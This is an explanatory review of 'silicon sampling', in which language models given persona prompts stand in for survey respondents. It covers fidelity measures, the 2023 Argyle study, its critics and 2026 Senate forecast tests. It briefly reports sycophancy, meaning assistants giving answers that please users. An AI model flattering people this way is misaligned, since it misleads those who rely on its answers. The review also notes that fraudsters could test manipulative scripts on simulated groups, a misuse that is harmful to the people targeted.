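# Simulating demographic groups with language models: validity as a research tool and risk of misuse

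## How a language model is made to answer as a member of a group

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces in place of human respondents. A researcher gives the model a description of a person, called a persona prompt (say, a 70-year-old Black woman in Georgia who votes Democratic), asks a survey question, and records the answer. The researcher repeats this with hundreds or thousands of descriptions until there are enough answers to tabulate like an ordinary poll. The term "silicon sampling" comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a study of simulated American voters published in a journal in 2023. Political scientists, market researchers and some polling firms now use or test the method.

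Simulated respondents appeal to researchers because they cost less than human ones. *Valid Survey Response Simulations* (Gligorić) puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. One of the studies by Argyle and colleagues collected about 4,000 short texts from simulated respondents for $29. Human respondents are also getting harder to find. Between 0.5 and 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). Even a well-run standing panel loses most of the people it first approaches. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent for a survey of 5,119 adults.

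This problem is worst for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of adults would account for about 100 of those 5,119 respondents unless the pollster recruited more of them, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. A model can produce ten thousand answers for the same group in an afternoon. This speed is also useful, especially before a survey begins. Gligorić gives the example of a researcher trying three wordings of a question about eating fruit on simulated respondents before paying any real ones.

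The usefulness of these simulations depends on their validity, meaning whether the simulated answers match what the people described would have answered. Greater validity might also help those who want to manipulate the groups. Argyle and colleagues warned that models with such fidelity could help someone target groups for misinformation, manipulation and fraud. This is usually called dual use, because the same tool serves legitimate and harmful ends. A health agency looking for the vaccine leaflet that reassures elderly widows would run much the same procedure as a fraudster looking for the phone script that frightens them. The kind of accuracy needed may differ, though, since a pollster needs the right percentages, while a manipulator might only need to know which of two messages works better.

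### One simulated interview, step by step

The researcher starts by choosing who is in the sample. Leaving this to the model would be a mistake, because the people who write the internet text on which it trained are not a cross-section of any population. Argyle and colleagues put the correction in terms of probabilities. Let *B* be a person's background and *V* the answer. The share of the population giving each answer is then

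P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

A census or survey file supplies P(B), the mix of backgrounds, and the model supplies only P(V | B), the answers that people of a given background tend to give. This corrects the makeup of the sample but does not improve the model's answers for each background. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) therefore treats a correct demographic mix as necessary but not sufficient for valid responses.

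Morris and colleagues, writing for Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people, describe a full modern version of the procedure. They took the records of 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey that covers age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence. Those records don't include political opinions, so the team trained statistical models on about 15,000 of its own interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their finances and main source of news. The predicted distributions differed from the real ones by about 3.6 points on average, so the sample contained some error before the language model answered any questions. Argyle and colleagues avoided that problem by copying the traits of real participants in election surveys, so each simulated person had a human counterpart.

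Early persona prompts were short first-person statements: "Racially, I am white. I am male. Financially, I am upper-class." Prompts about vote choice ended with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", which the model completed. Morris and colleagues instead wrote each persona as the record of a background interview. One of their simulated respondents is a Black man aged 45 to 64 in metropolitan South Carolina, with a high-school diploma or less and a household income under $25,000. He is an independent, calls himself very liberal, did not vote in 2024, says his finances have got worse, and gets his news from television.

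The question follows, with its answer options. Models tend to favour particular option labels and react to wording, so Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, randomly vary the phrasing of the instructions and the persona, and shuffle the options wherever they have no natural order. Other instructions steer the result more directly. Morris and colleagues told the model that "don't know" should get 2 to 5 percent on presidential approval and 18 to 35 percent on obscure policy questions. Those ranges are a reasonable description of how people behave, but the "don't know" figures in such a poll then come partly from the pollster's instructions.

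The researcher then extracts the answer from the model's text and repeats the process for each question and persona. The resulting data file looks like one from a survey. The analyst can weight it with the usual survey methods, by adjusting how much each simulated person counts until the weighted sample matches the census on traits such as age, race and education, and then tabulate the answers by subgroup.

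Adding simulated respondents does not reduce error the way adding human respondents to a poll does. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Extra personas reduce random noise, but most of the error came from other sources. A margin of error calculated from the number of simulated respondents therefore means very little.

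### Three ways to get a distribution

A survey reports a distribution of answers, such as 40% approve and 55% disapprove. There are three ways to get such a distribution from a language model, and which works best depends partly on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, like all the familiar chatbots, is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

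The oldest way to get a distribution of answers is to read the model's probabilities. Before it writes anything, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took the log-probabilities of the option letters (A, B, C and so on), exponentiated them, and rescaled them to sum to one. Argyle and colleagues did the same with candidates' names, adding together the probabilities of "Trump", "trump" and "TRUMP". This method is exact and takes little compute where the probabilities are available, but many commercial services reveal them only for the few most likely tokens. It also gets clumsy when the options are long or numerous. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that each distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900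 runs of the model.

The second way is to draw one answer per persona and count the answers, as a pollster would. This is the standard procedure, and it yields individual records that an analyst can cross-tabulate. It assumes that the model's answers vary from one call to the next as much as answers vary among real people who fit the description, which is often untrue of instruction-tuned models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions for 57% of persona-question pairs.

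The researcher can also ask the model to write down the percentages. The request can be about a single persona, and the analyst then averages over personas. Morris and colleagues worked this way, and *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which asks for four probabilities that sum to one and tells the model not to assume that a person always answers the same way. The request can also be about a whole group or country, with no personas.

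Comparing the three requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A common one is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five models of that period on political questions, cross-national questions and tastes in books. GPT-4's stated percentages were on average 0.23 away from the human answers. When the model wrote out a string of thirty sample answers instead, the distance was 0.28, and for its raw probabilities it was 0.55. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36, so the raw probabilities were worse than professing total ignorance. Jang and colleagues got a similar ordering on 100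 Pew questions: 0.46 for one answer per persona, 0.22 for a single request for the national percentages. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that demographic personas tripled the error compared with asking for the aggregate. (Prolific, like Verasight, sells access to human participants.)

On this evidence, anyone who wants only the percentages should ask for the percentages. I would not call the result a survey, though.

 

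A stated percentage is more like an expert's forecast, and researchers cannot check it in advance for a new population with no human data. It also covers only one question at a time, so it doesn't show which answers go together, and it provides no simulated individuals to test a message on. Researchers who need either of these still have to sample answers one persona at a time.

### Levels of fidelity

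Fidelity is how closely simulated answers match those of the people being simulated. A fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows the level at which it was measured.

| Level | What the analyst compares | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Population total | Share of everyone giving each answer | Mean absolute error in points, or a distance between distributions |
| Subgroup total | The same shares within one group | The same measures, group by group |
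| Relations between answers | Which answers and traits occur together | Difference between human and simulated correlations |
| Individual answers | A simulated person and the real counterpart | Accuracy relative to people's own consistency on retest |
| Treatment effects | Change in answers caused by a message | Correlation of predicted with actual effects, and error in their size |

If 40% of people approve of a policy, 55% disapprove and 5% don't know, and the simulation gives totals of 44%, 50% and 6%, the errors are 4, 5 and 1 percentage points. The mean absolute error is then 3.3 points and the total variation distance is 0.05. A second real poll would also have some error, so zero is too strict a standard for a simulation. Morris and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their human interviews and measured how much the results differed from those of the full set.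 A simulation that differs no more than these samples do is as accurate as a new poll of 1,000 people.

Simulated answers can be more accurate for a whole population than for its subgroups, because subgroup errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the same study, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole population, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough, and the simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough.

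Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, and compared the results in the human and simulated data. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) builds a full table of correlations for each dataset and checks whether the same pairs of questions are correlated in both and whether those correlations are equally strong.

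A model's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers should be compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, which *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found to be 46.6% in a Taiwanese election survey. The ceiling is how consistently people repeat their own answers. In retests for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), participants gave the same answer two weeks later on 80% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and on 58% of personality items. Analysts therefore often divide the model's accuracy by the retest figure. A simulation described in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) was right on 72.8% of items, while people repeated their own answers on 79.5%, so its relative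 accuracy was 92%.

That simulation drew on interviews and earlier survey answers. Demographic traits alone tell a model much less about a particular person. Gligorić shows this with food diaries. Among white women aged 66 to 70, of similar weight and on no special diet, daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories, and a model given only this description could not tell the women apart.

A treatment effect is the average change in an answer caused by showing people a message or some other stimulus. Researchers usually test a model by correlating the effects it predicts with those measured in many past experiments. A model can score well on this test by getting the order of the effects right, even if it gets their scale wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times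 too large. Errors of that size would make a cost-benefit analysis wrong, but someone could still use the predictions to pick the strongest message, for good or bad ends.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) stresses that success at reproducing survey totals, individual answers, or the relations between answers and respondents' traits does not imply success at the other two. The difference between reproducing totals and reproducing relations is the easiest to miss.

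### A worked example with two questions

Suppose a group of 100 people answers two yes/no questions, "Are you satisfied with your life?" and "Are you happy?" *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) uses this pair of questions to make the point, but the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Satisfied and happy | Satisfied, not happy | Happy, not satisfied | Neither |
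|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Simulated people | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each question gets 50 yes answers in both rows. The marginal distributions (the share giving each answer to one question) therefore agree exactly, and checking either question alone would show no error. But the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers occurs, is badly wrong. The two answers always match among the humans, a correlation of 1, but have a correlation of 0 among the simulated people. Half of the simulated people hold a combination of views that no human in the group holds. A charity that used the simulation to estimate how many people are both unhappy and dissatisfied would plan for 25 people when there are 50.

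This error arises easily when the researcher asks each question in a separate call. Among personas with the same description, nothing then links one answer to the next, so the answers are paired at random, as Kumagae and Kaneko point out. Putting the earlier answers in the prompt creates a link. Huang and colleagues found that doing this in models trained further on survey data improved the relations between answers but made the percentages for single questions less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

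Kumagae and Kaneko looked for the same fault in real surveys. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measured the distance from each human to the nearest simulated person. A score of 1 means the simulated people were as close as another sample of humans would be, and higher scores mean they were farther away. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple generator that drew each answer independently from the human percentages, and so made the mistake in the table above, scored 1.16, though it had the advantage of working from the real percentages. Some models matched or beat the generator when they were larger, reasoned more or were given a full history of earlier answers, but none matched a simple statistical model that also included the correlations between pairs of answers.

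## The 2023 study of simulated American voters and the dispute it began

In the first large study of silicon samples, Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University aimed to do more than match totals. They wanted to know whether GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, reproduced the way opinions, backgrounds and habits go together in particular groups. The team argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each typical of some group of people, and that the right persona prompt could bring out one group's biases at a time. At the time, most researchers treated bias as a single defect of the whole model.

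They called this property algorithmic fidelity. Their definition is the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in a range of human subpopulations. They set four criteria:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Readers can infer the persona's background from the answers.
3. The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
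4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

The team asked for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups, but set no numerical threshold for any criterion. Later researchers could therefore look at similar numbers and disagree about whether a model had passed.

### What GPT-3 got right

In the first of three studies, GPT-3's simulated people listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats, as respondents to an earlier survey had done. The team then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists from both groups. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly somewhat more often for the human lists (59.5%) than for GPT-3's (52.2%), and both rates were above the 33% expected by chance.

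The second study made the method known. The team took respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, and built a first-person backstory for each from up to ten traits, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about whom that person had voted for.

| Election | Republican share, ANES respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, pure independents |
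|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The vote shares exclude minor candidates. The correlations are tetrachoric, which means they treat each yes/no answer as showing whether a hidden continuous variable is above or below a threshold. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 election tested the model on events that the text didn't cover.

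Pure independents, who lean towards neither party, were the one group the model could not match. Argyle and colleagues pointed out that such people are hard for anyone to predict, because they follow politics less and often do not vote. Another possible explanation is that the model depended on party labels. A backstory that states someone's party and ideology nearly determines how that person votes, so the high correlations may show little more than that GPT-3 could link parties to their candidates. For pure independents, the party label did not help, and the other traits in the backstory were not enough to make up for it.

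In the third study, a harder test, the team gave GPT-3 eleven of each 2016 respondent's real survey answers and had it predict the twelfth, repeating this for each question. They then used Cramér's V to compare how strongly each pair of items was related in the human and simulated data, and found an average difference of 0.026. That is a very close match, though GPT-3 had eleven real answers from the same person each time it predicted one.

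Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could "confidently" use silicon samples of Americans to explore political hypotheses before paying for human subjects. They also warned that private actors would "inevitably employ these models for less noble ends", and called for open research and a clear ethical standard in response.

Commercial use has grown since then. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* (2026) reports that Aaru, a start-up that sells simulated respondents, has reached a valuation of $1 billion and works mostly for businesses such as EY and McDonald's. Political use is harder to see. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told the newsletter that any campaign using the method is "keeping it incredibly quiet".

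### The first objections

Vote choice is an unusually easy thing to predict from a person's traits. In 2023 *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* extended the comparison to 1,498 questions from Pew surveys, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, with nine models and 60 American groups. Its measure takes account of the order of the answers. For a question with N options it is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

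averaged over questions, where W is the average number of steps by which answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose all the humans say "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always says "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always says "not at all" scores 0. Total variation distance would count both as equally wrong.

When given no persona, every model was further from the country as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. Most models differed from the country about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback had often increased the difference. text-davinci-003, which was trained this way, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it matched liberals (0.72) better than very conservative people (0.66).

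Santurkar and colleagues then tried persona prompts for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They stated the group's identity in three ways and counted whichever worked best for each question, which favours the models. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but only modestly and by about the same amount for every group, so the groups a model had matched badly before were still matched worse than the others.

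This is consistent with the voting result, since a single label such as "Jewish" or "Republican" is much less informative about a person than ten traits are. Some of the gap may also arise because the team relied on the models' raw probabilities, the method that did worst in the later test by Meister and colleagues.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) also used the ANES. They gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, the traits of 7,530 respondents from 2016 and 2020, and generated 30 simulated people for each. The simulated people rated 16 groups and parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Their overall averages were close to the survey's, and they ranked the groups largely correctly. Within each party, though, their ratings were often 10 to 20 points too extreme, which made them more hostile overall than the real respondents.

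The simulated answers also varied too little, and the team worked out what this would cost someone planning a study. Take a researcher who wants to test whether the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other has grown since 2012. For a 99% chance of detecting the growth at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 2.33)² × (standard deviation / size of the change)².

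In the human data, the change is 7.8 points and the standard deviation is 31.4, so a study would need about 300 people to detect the change. In the simulated data, the change is larger (12.5) and the standard deviation is smaller (16.1), and the team calculated that 33 people would be enough. A researcher who recruited only 33 people would have about a 30% chance of detecting the real change. Argyle and colleagues had recommended using simulations to plan human studies, so this result counts against a use that the method's supporters considered safest.

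The simulated data also reproduced the relations between traits and answers poorly. The team ran regressions, which estimate how much each trait raises or lowers a rating when the others stay the same. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The coefficients for ideology matched best, and those for traits such as age and income matched much less well.

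The results were also hard to reproduce. The team ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were close to the April ones, but by July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had risen and the warmest had fallen. Researchers can avoid such changes by running an open model on their own machines, though this takes more hardware and programming.

Newer models can err in the opposite direction. The simulated partisans that Morris and colleagues produced in 2026 were too moderate, while those from 2023 were too extreme. The two studies used different questions, so this is only a rough comparison, but a correction developed for one model could easily make the next one less accurate.

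### One good result and nine bad ones

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, asked whether the method needs records of real individuals. They drew each of eight traits separately from its distribution among 5,441 respondents to the 2020 ANES, so a simulated person's party was unrelated to that person's ideology or race. Over ten runs, GPT-3.5 gave Joe Biden an average of 57.4% of the vote, compared with 58.9% among the human respondents. When the team copied the respondents' actual combinations of traits, Biden got 55.6%.

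Oddly, simulated voters with scrambled traits did better than faithful copies of real people, which suggests that an accurate total is weak evidence of realistic voters. The party figures help explain this. In the simulation, 99.96% of Democrats chose Biden and 99.22% of Republicans chose Trump, so the total depended mostly on how many of each the sample contained and on how the model split the independents, whom it again matched worst.

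The team then tested ten other questions, and the simulated answers were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones on only one, income inequality. With samples this large, even a gap of about two points is statistically significant, but many of the gaps were far larger, and they varied by group.

| | White, human | White, simulated | Black, human | Black, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
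| Growing diversity makes the country better | 54% | 87% | 55% | 98% |
| Supports same-sex marriage | 70% | 77% | 57% | 96% |

The simulation put the two groups in the wrong order on same-sex marriage, so anyone using it to find the less supportive group would have chosen the wrong one. Across all ten questions, the simulation fit white respondents best and Black respondents worst. Sun and colleagues suspected that developers had trained the model to avoid offence and that this training outweighed the persona on sensitive subjects.

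GPT-3.5 is old, but practitioners still report the same fault. Hagner said in 2026 that the early experiments presented to pollsters failed to produce simulated respondents as racist, sexist or negative as real ones.

### The defenders' reply

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of these findings but dispute what follows from them. They argue that most studies have tried only a small fraction of the ways to improve a simulation, so poor results so far do not prove that the method must fail. They also point to successes, including GPT-4's predictions of the results of 70 survey experiments. They name five challenges and call all of them tractable.

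The first is diversity, by which they mean that simulated people vary too little. They suggest describing each person in more detail, for example with interview transcripts, and adding more randomness when the model picks its words. Asking the model for a whole distribution of answers at once may also help.

The second, bias, means systematic inaccuracy about a particular group. They distinguish this from social bias in the usual sense. About 90% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies are men, so a simulation that made half of them women would be less stereotyped but also less accurate. Part of the remedy is to rely less on bare labels, because a phrase like "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" may steer a model towards text about ethnicity when the researcher wanted the sort of thing such a man would say.

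Their third challenge is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to give answers that please the user. They propose telling the model to predict people's answers as an outside expert would, instead of role-playing them. Researchers could also use base models, though tests of these have given mixed results, or train a model further so that it behaves less like an assistant.

The last two are alienness and generalization. Alienness means that a model reaches humanlike answers by processes unlike human ones. In personality tests, for example, models reproduce the broad patterns but are inaccurate on individual items, and the traits correlate too strongly in their answers. Generalization means staying accurate for populations and questions that researchers have not studied.

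The argument that these problems are tractable is much stronger for the first three than for alienness and generalization. For the first three, a researcher can already try a longer prompt or a different instruction and measure the result. For the other two, the paper recommends better theory and repeated testing, and relies on expected advances in AI to solve much of what remains. That may be right, but generalization matters most to anyone simulating a group for which there are no human data.

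For now, Anthis and colleagues endorse using simulations for pilot studies, which look for problems before a human study begins, and exploratory studies, which look for ideas worth testing. A false lead does little harm in either case if people are going to answer the real questions later. As accuracy improves, they would extend this to replications and to complete studies of things that no one could try on people, such as a large change in government policy.

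Even this use has a problem, because they include estimating effect sizes among the purposes of a pilot. At that step, the researcher in the earlier example ended up with 33 people when 300 were needed. Simulated respondents seem safe enough for spotting a confusing question, but they are much less safe for deciding how many people to recruit.

### Measurement or forecast

Defenders and early critics agreed that the matter should be settled by comparing simulated answers with human ones. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, doubts that this is enough. The dispute became public in spring 2026, after the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, by Weatherby and Recht, pointed out that the "people" were Aaru's simulations, and Axios had to add a clarification.

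Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, makes the argument most carefully. A forecast predicts a quantity that will exist later, such as a count of ballots. Any method is acceptable, because the forecast can be checked against the count. A measurement must be tied to something that exists now and can be quantified. The share of voters who would back a candidate today is much vaguer than a ballot count, and researchers can learn about it only by asking people and then arguing about what the answers mean. Silicon samples are produced without asking anyone. Recht grants that language models are excellent at prediction but denies that this makes their output a measurement of opinion.

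One obvious reply is that ordinary polls are no longer pure measurements either. Strength In Numbers' *All polls are models now* (2026), by Morris, who also worked on the Verasight study, shows that four defensible ways of weighting the same interviews put the Democrats' lead in the race for Congress anywhere from 7.1 to 9.2 points. Recht had already conceded the point in *Unreal Is Here* (2026), carried by Theory of Computing Report, where he attributes the appeal of silicon sampling to the amount of simulation already in polling. He also doubts human polls. When he and Weatherby attacked the survey industry earlier, *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) replied that surveys are imperfect but "pretty good".

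Polls use models too, so a better way to distinguish them from simulations is to ask whether anyone has collected new data, as Silver Bulletin suggests. In a comment there, the forecaster Nate Silver gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump. A model might estimate their views reasonably well from past patterns, but it would not detect a shift in their opinions. Even a badly adjusted poll could, provided it reached some of them. Aaru gives its simulated people news to try to keep them current. This can change their answers, but the new answers are still guesses about how real people reacted.

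The 2020 result from Argyle and colleagues shows that a simulation can forecast an election accurately while measuring its survey respondents poorly. GPT-3 gave Trump 47.2%, six points more than the respondents it was imitating. But the ANES had too few Trump supporters that year. Its weighted estimate put Biden 11.2 points ahead, and he won by 4.5, which gives Trump just under 48% of the two-party vote. GPT-3 came within a point of that figure because it made the respondents too Republican, which happened to cancel the survey's error. Nothing in the method corrected for the missing Trump voters.

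Recht's objection holds against any use of simulated respondents to report what people currently think, including the Axios story, tracking opinion over time, and claiming to speak for a small group that pollsters rarely reach. It also counts against mixing simulated respondents into a poll as if they were interviews, as the Public Sentiment Institute did in 2026 when it added 114 of them to 373 real people.

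Simulations can still be used for forecasting, provided that somebody checks the forecasts. One election is a weak check. Shortly before the 2024 vote, for example, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, close to the 48.2% from Silver Bulletin's conventional model. A simulation that predicts what a poll would find is also a forecast, and a pollster can test it by running the poll. Simulations can also still be used for pilot studies, because the human study that follows provides a check.

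Predicting which of two messages will work better is also a forecast, and a fraudster can check it with the first hundred calls. The objection is a good reason not to publish simulated opinion as fact, but it does not protect against the misuse that Argyle and colleagues feared.

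## Simulated polls compared with real polls and elections in 2026

Elections are a good test of simulated respondents because a researcher can forecast the result and then compare the forecast with the count. Most researchers, however, have asked models about elections and polls that were already over. The models' training data, which includes news articles and encyclopedias, may have contained those results. If a model reproduces them, researchers can't tell whether it inferred how the simulated groups would vote or had memorized the results.

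For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns generated forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races and froze them five weeks before the November 2026 vote, so the model could not have read the results. Freezing the forecasts also prevented the researchers from adjusting the prompt until the model got the results right, which people who already know the results can do without meaning to. Argyle and colleagues' test on the 2020 election had only the first protection, because GPT-3's training text ended before the election but the team knew who had won.

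### Fourteen Senate races

The team started with a table of 21 million cells, which recorded how many people had each combination of traits. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 national figures for party identification, and drew 1,000 personas for each state. They then used GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

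The forecasts were scored on the two-party margin, which is the Democrat's lead over the Republican when only their votes count. The measure was root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses:

RMSE = √[ (1/14) Σ (forecast margin − actual margin)² ].

Errors in a margin are about twice as large as errors in vote shares. A forecast of 52–48 in a race that ends 48–52 misses the margin by 8 points but each candidate's share by only 4. The errors below are in margins, so they look worse than they would if measured in vote shares.

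| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error remaining without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared RMSE equals the squared average lean plus the square of the error that remains after removing that lean. By this formula, about two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the simulation and the polls came from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. Apart from that lean, the simulation was nearly as good as the polls at estimating the differences between states.

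The language model may not deserve much credit for this. The table of voters already contained the 2024 results, and a forecast that just repeated them would also get many of the differences between states right. The 2024 results may also help explain the lean. If most simulated voters stuck with the party they had backed in 2024, the forecast would miss part of any later swing to the Democrats. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) found that pre-election polls of real people also generally understated the Democrats' advantage, although they got the direction of the election right.

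Fourteen races are too few to rank the two methods with much confidence. Even if the races were independent, the simulation's RMSE would have a standard error of very roughly 8.3/√28, or 1.6 points, which is close to the difference of 1.9 between the methods. The races were not independent, because a national swing affects every state at once. The methods also differ by only one race in how many winners they called correctly, and the returns were still preliminary when the team compared them with the forecasts on November 5. I think the test is good evidence that this simulation did not beat the polls, and weaker evidence that it was worse.

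Still, a tie would be disappointing, because Verasight calls this arguably a best case for the method. Party loyalty makes votes easier to predict than most opinions, and models are trained on a great deal of text about American elections. The team also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before its publication. Comparing those answers with the real ones will extend the test beyond the Senate vote.

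### The voters the simulation got wrong

The team compared subgroups of simulated voters with estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The correlation was 0.79, so the simulation mostly got the direction of demographic divides right. But it understated their size, which does not lower the correlation.

The simulation erred most among young voters, pure independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also failed to match pure independents, so this weakness has persisted in much more capable models. A campaign might most want to understand these three groups, because their votes are less settled.

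This benchmark may include some of Verasight's own interviews. Verasight advertises itself as a primary data contributor to the 2026 Voter Poll by SSRS, another survey firm, and that is probably the poll CNN reported. If so, the comparison would be less independent than the one with the vote count, though not wrong.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight's earlier work suggests why tests on past events can overstate the method's accuracy. In their 2026 national study, described above, Morris and colleagues compared their system, THESEUS, with a real poll. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of the poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 on the generic ballot, a standard question about which party's candidate for Congress people would vote for. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points.

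The average error was 6.6 points, a little over three times the error on the two familiar questions. This is a fairer measure of how much accuracy fell than the firm's "roughly seven times worse", which compares the largest error with the smallest.

Pollsters constantly ask about presidential approval and the generic ballot, so the close match on these two questions could reflect the model's memory of published results, skill at simulating people, or both. Simulations are also least useful for these questions, because plenty of human polls already exist. A client is more likely to need a simulation for a new policy, an obscure candidate or an unreleased product, and accuracy on Trump approval is a poor guide to accuracy on those.

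Morris found the same pattern in 2025 in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and the gaps between simulated and human answers grew on questions outside the training data. Demographic subgroups were off by 8 points on average. A later report in the series, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, gives an average subgroup error of 10 points, which could reach 30 for the smallest groups. A buyer who checked only the best model's overall percentages on well-known questions would have missed most of these errors.

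In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight tried to improve its simulated answers by prompting GPT-5 to reason step by step and telling it whether each person had voted in the past and how they had answered a related question about attitudes. The simulated answers still did not consistently match the survey, and the extra information sometimes made them less accurate. Adding true facts to a persona prompt is therefore not a safe way to improve it without checking the results against human data.

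In the 2026 study, Morris and colleagues tried newer models, combinations of models, and live news. None of these improved the answers, and some made them worse. The news result matters because Aaru also feeds news to its simulated people, though its method may work better than Verasight's.

### Pew's comparison and the opposite error

Pew Research Center also compared simulated respondents with high-quality polls of the public. It used profile information to build digital twins, each a simulation of one particular person. In Pew's September 2026 report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five co-authors (2026) concluded that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

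The much older models studied by Santurkar and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues also simulated very conservative people and Black respondents inaccurately. The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or one set of questions. It is a serious fault because people often recommend the method for hard-to-reach groups.

The Pew team also found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Near-universal answers can be especially harmful because they hide minority views within a group. A charity or campaign that trusted such a figure would not think to ask why some members disagreed.

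Pew's simulation made groups too different and Verasight's made them too similar, but the same model could produce either error depending on how a researcher collects its answers. Verasight averaged probabilities, so a persona with a 70% chance of voting Democratic counted as 0.7 of a Democratic vote. With this method, a model whose probabilities are too close to 50% for every persona will make every group look too evenly split. If a researcher instead takes one answer per persona and the model nearly always picks the most likely option, the same persona counts as a whole Democratic vote, and a group of such personas looks unanimous.

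Near-universal answers like Pew's are to be expected from single answers of this kind. The same explanation would also account for why Bisbee and colleagues, who generated individual respondents, got partisans who were too extreme, while Morris and colleagues, who asked for percentages, got partisans who were too moderate. The explanation is still uncertain because these studies also used different models, personas and questions. The Senate test covered only votes, while Pew studied opinion more broadly.

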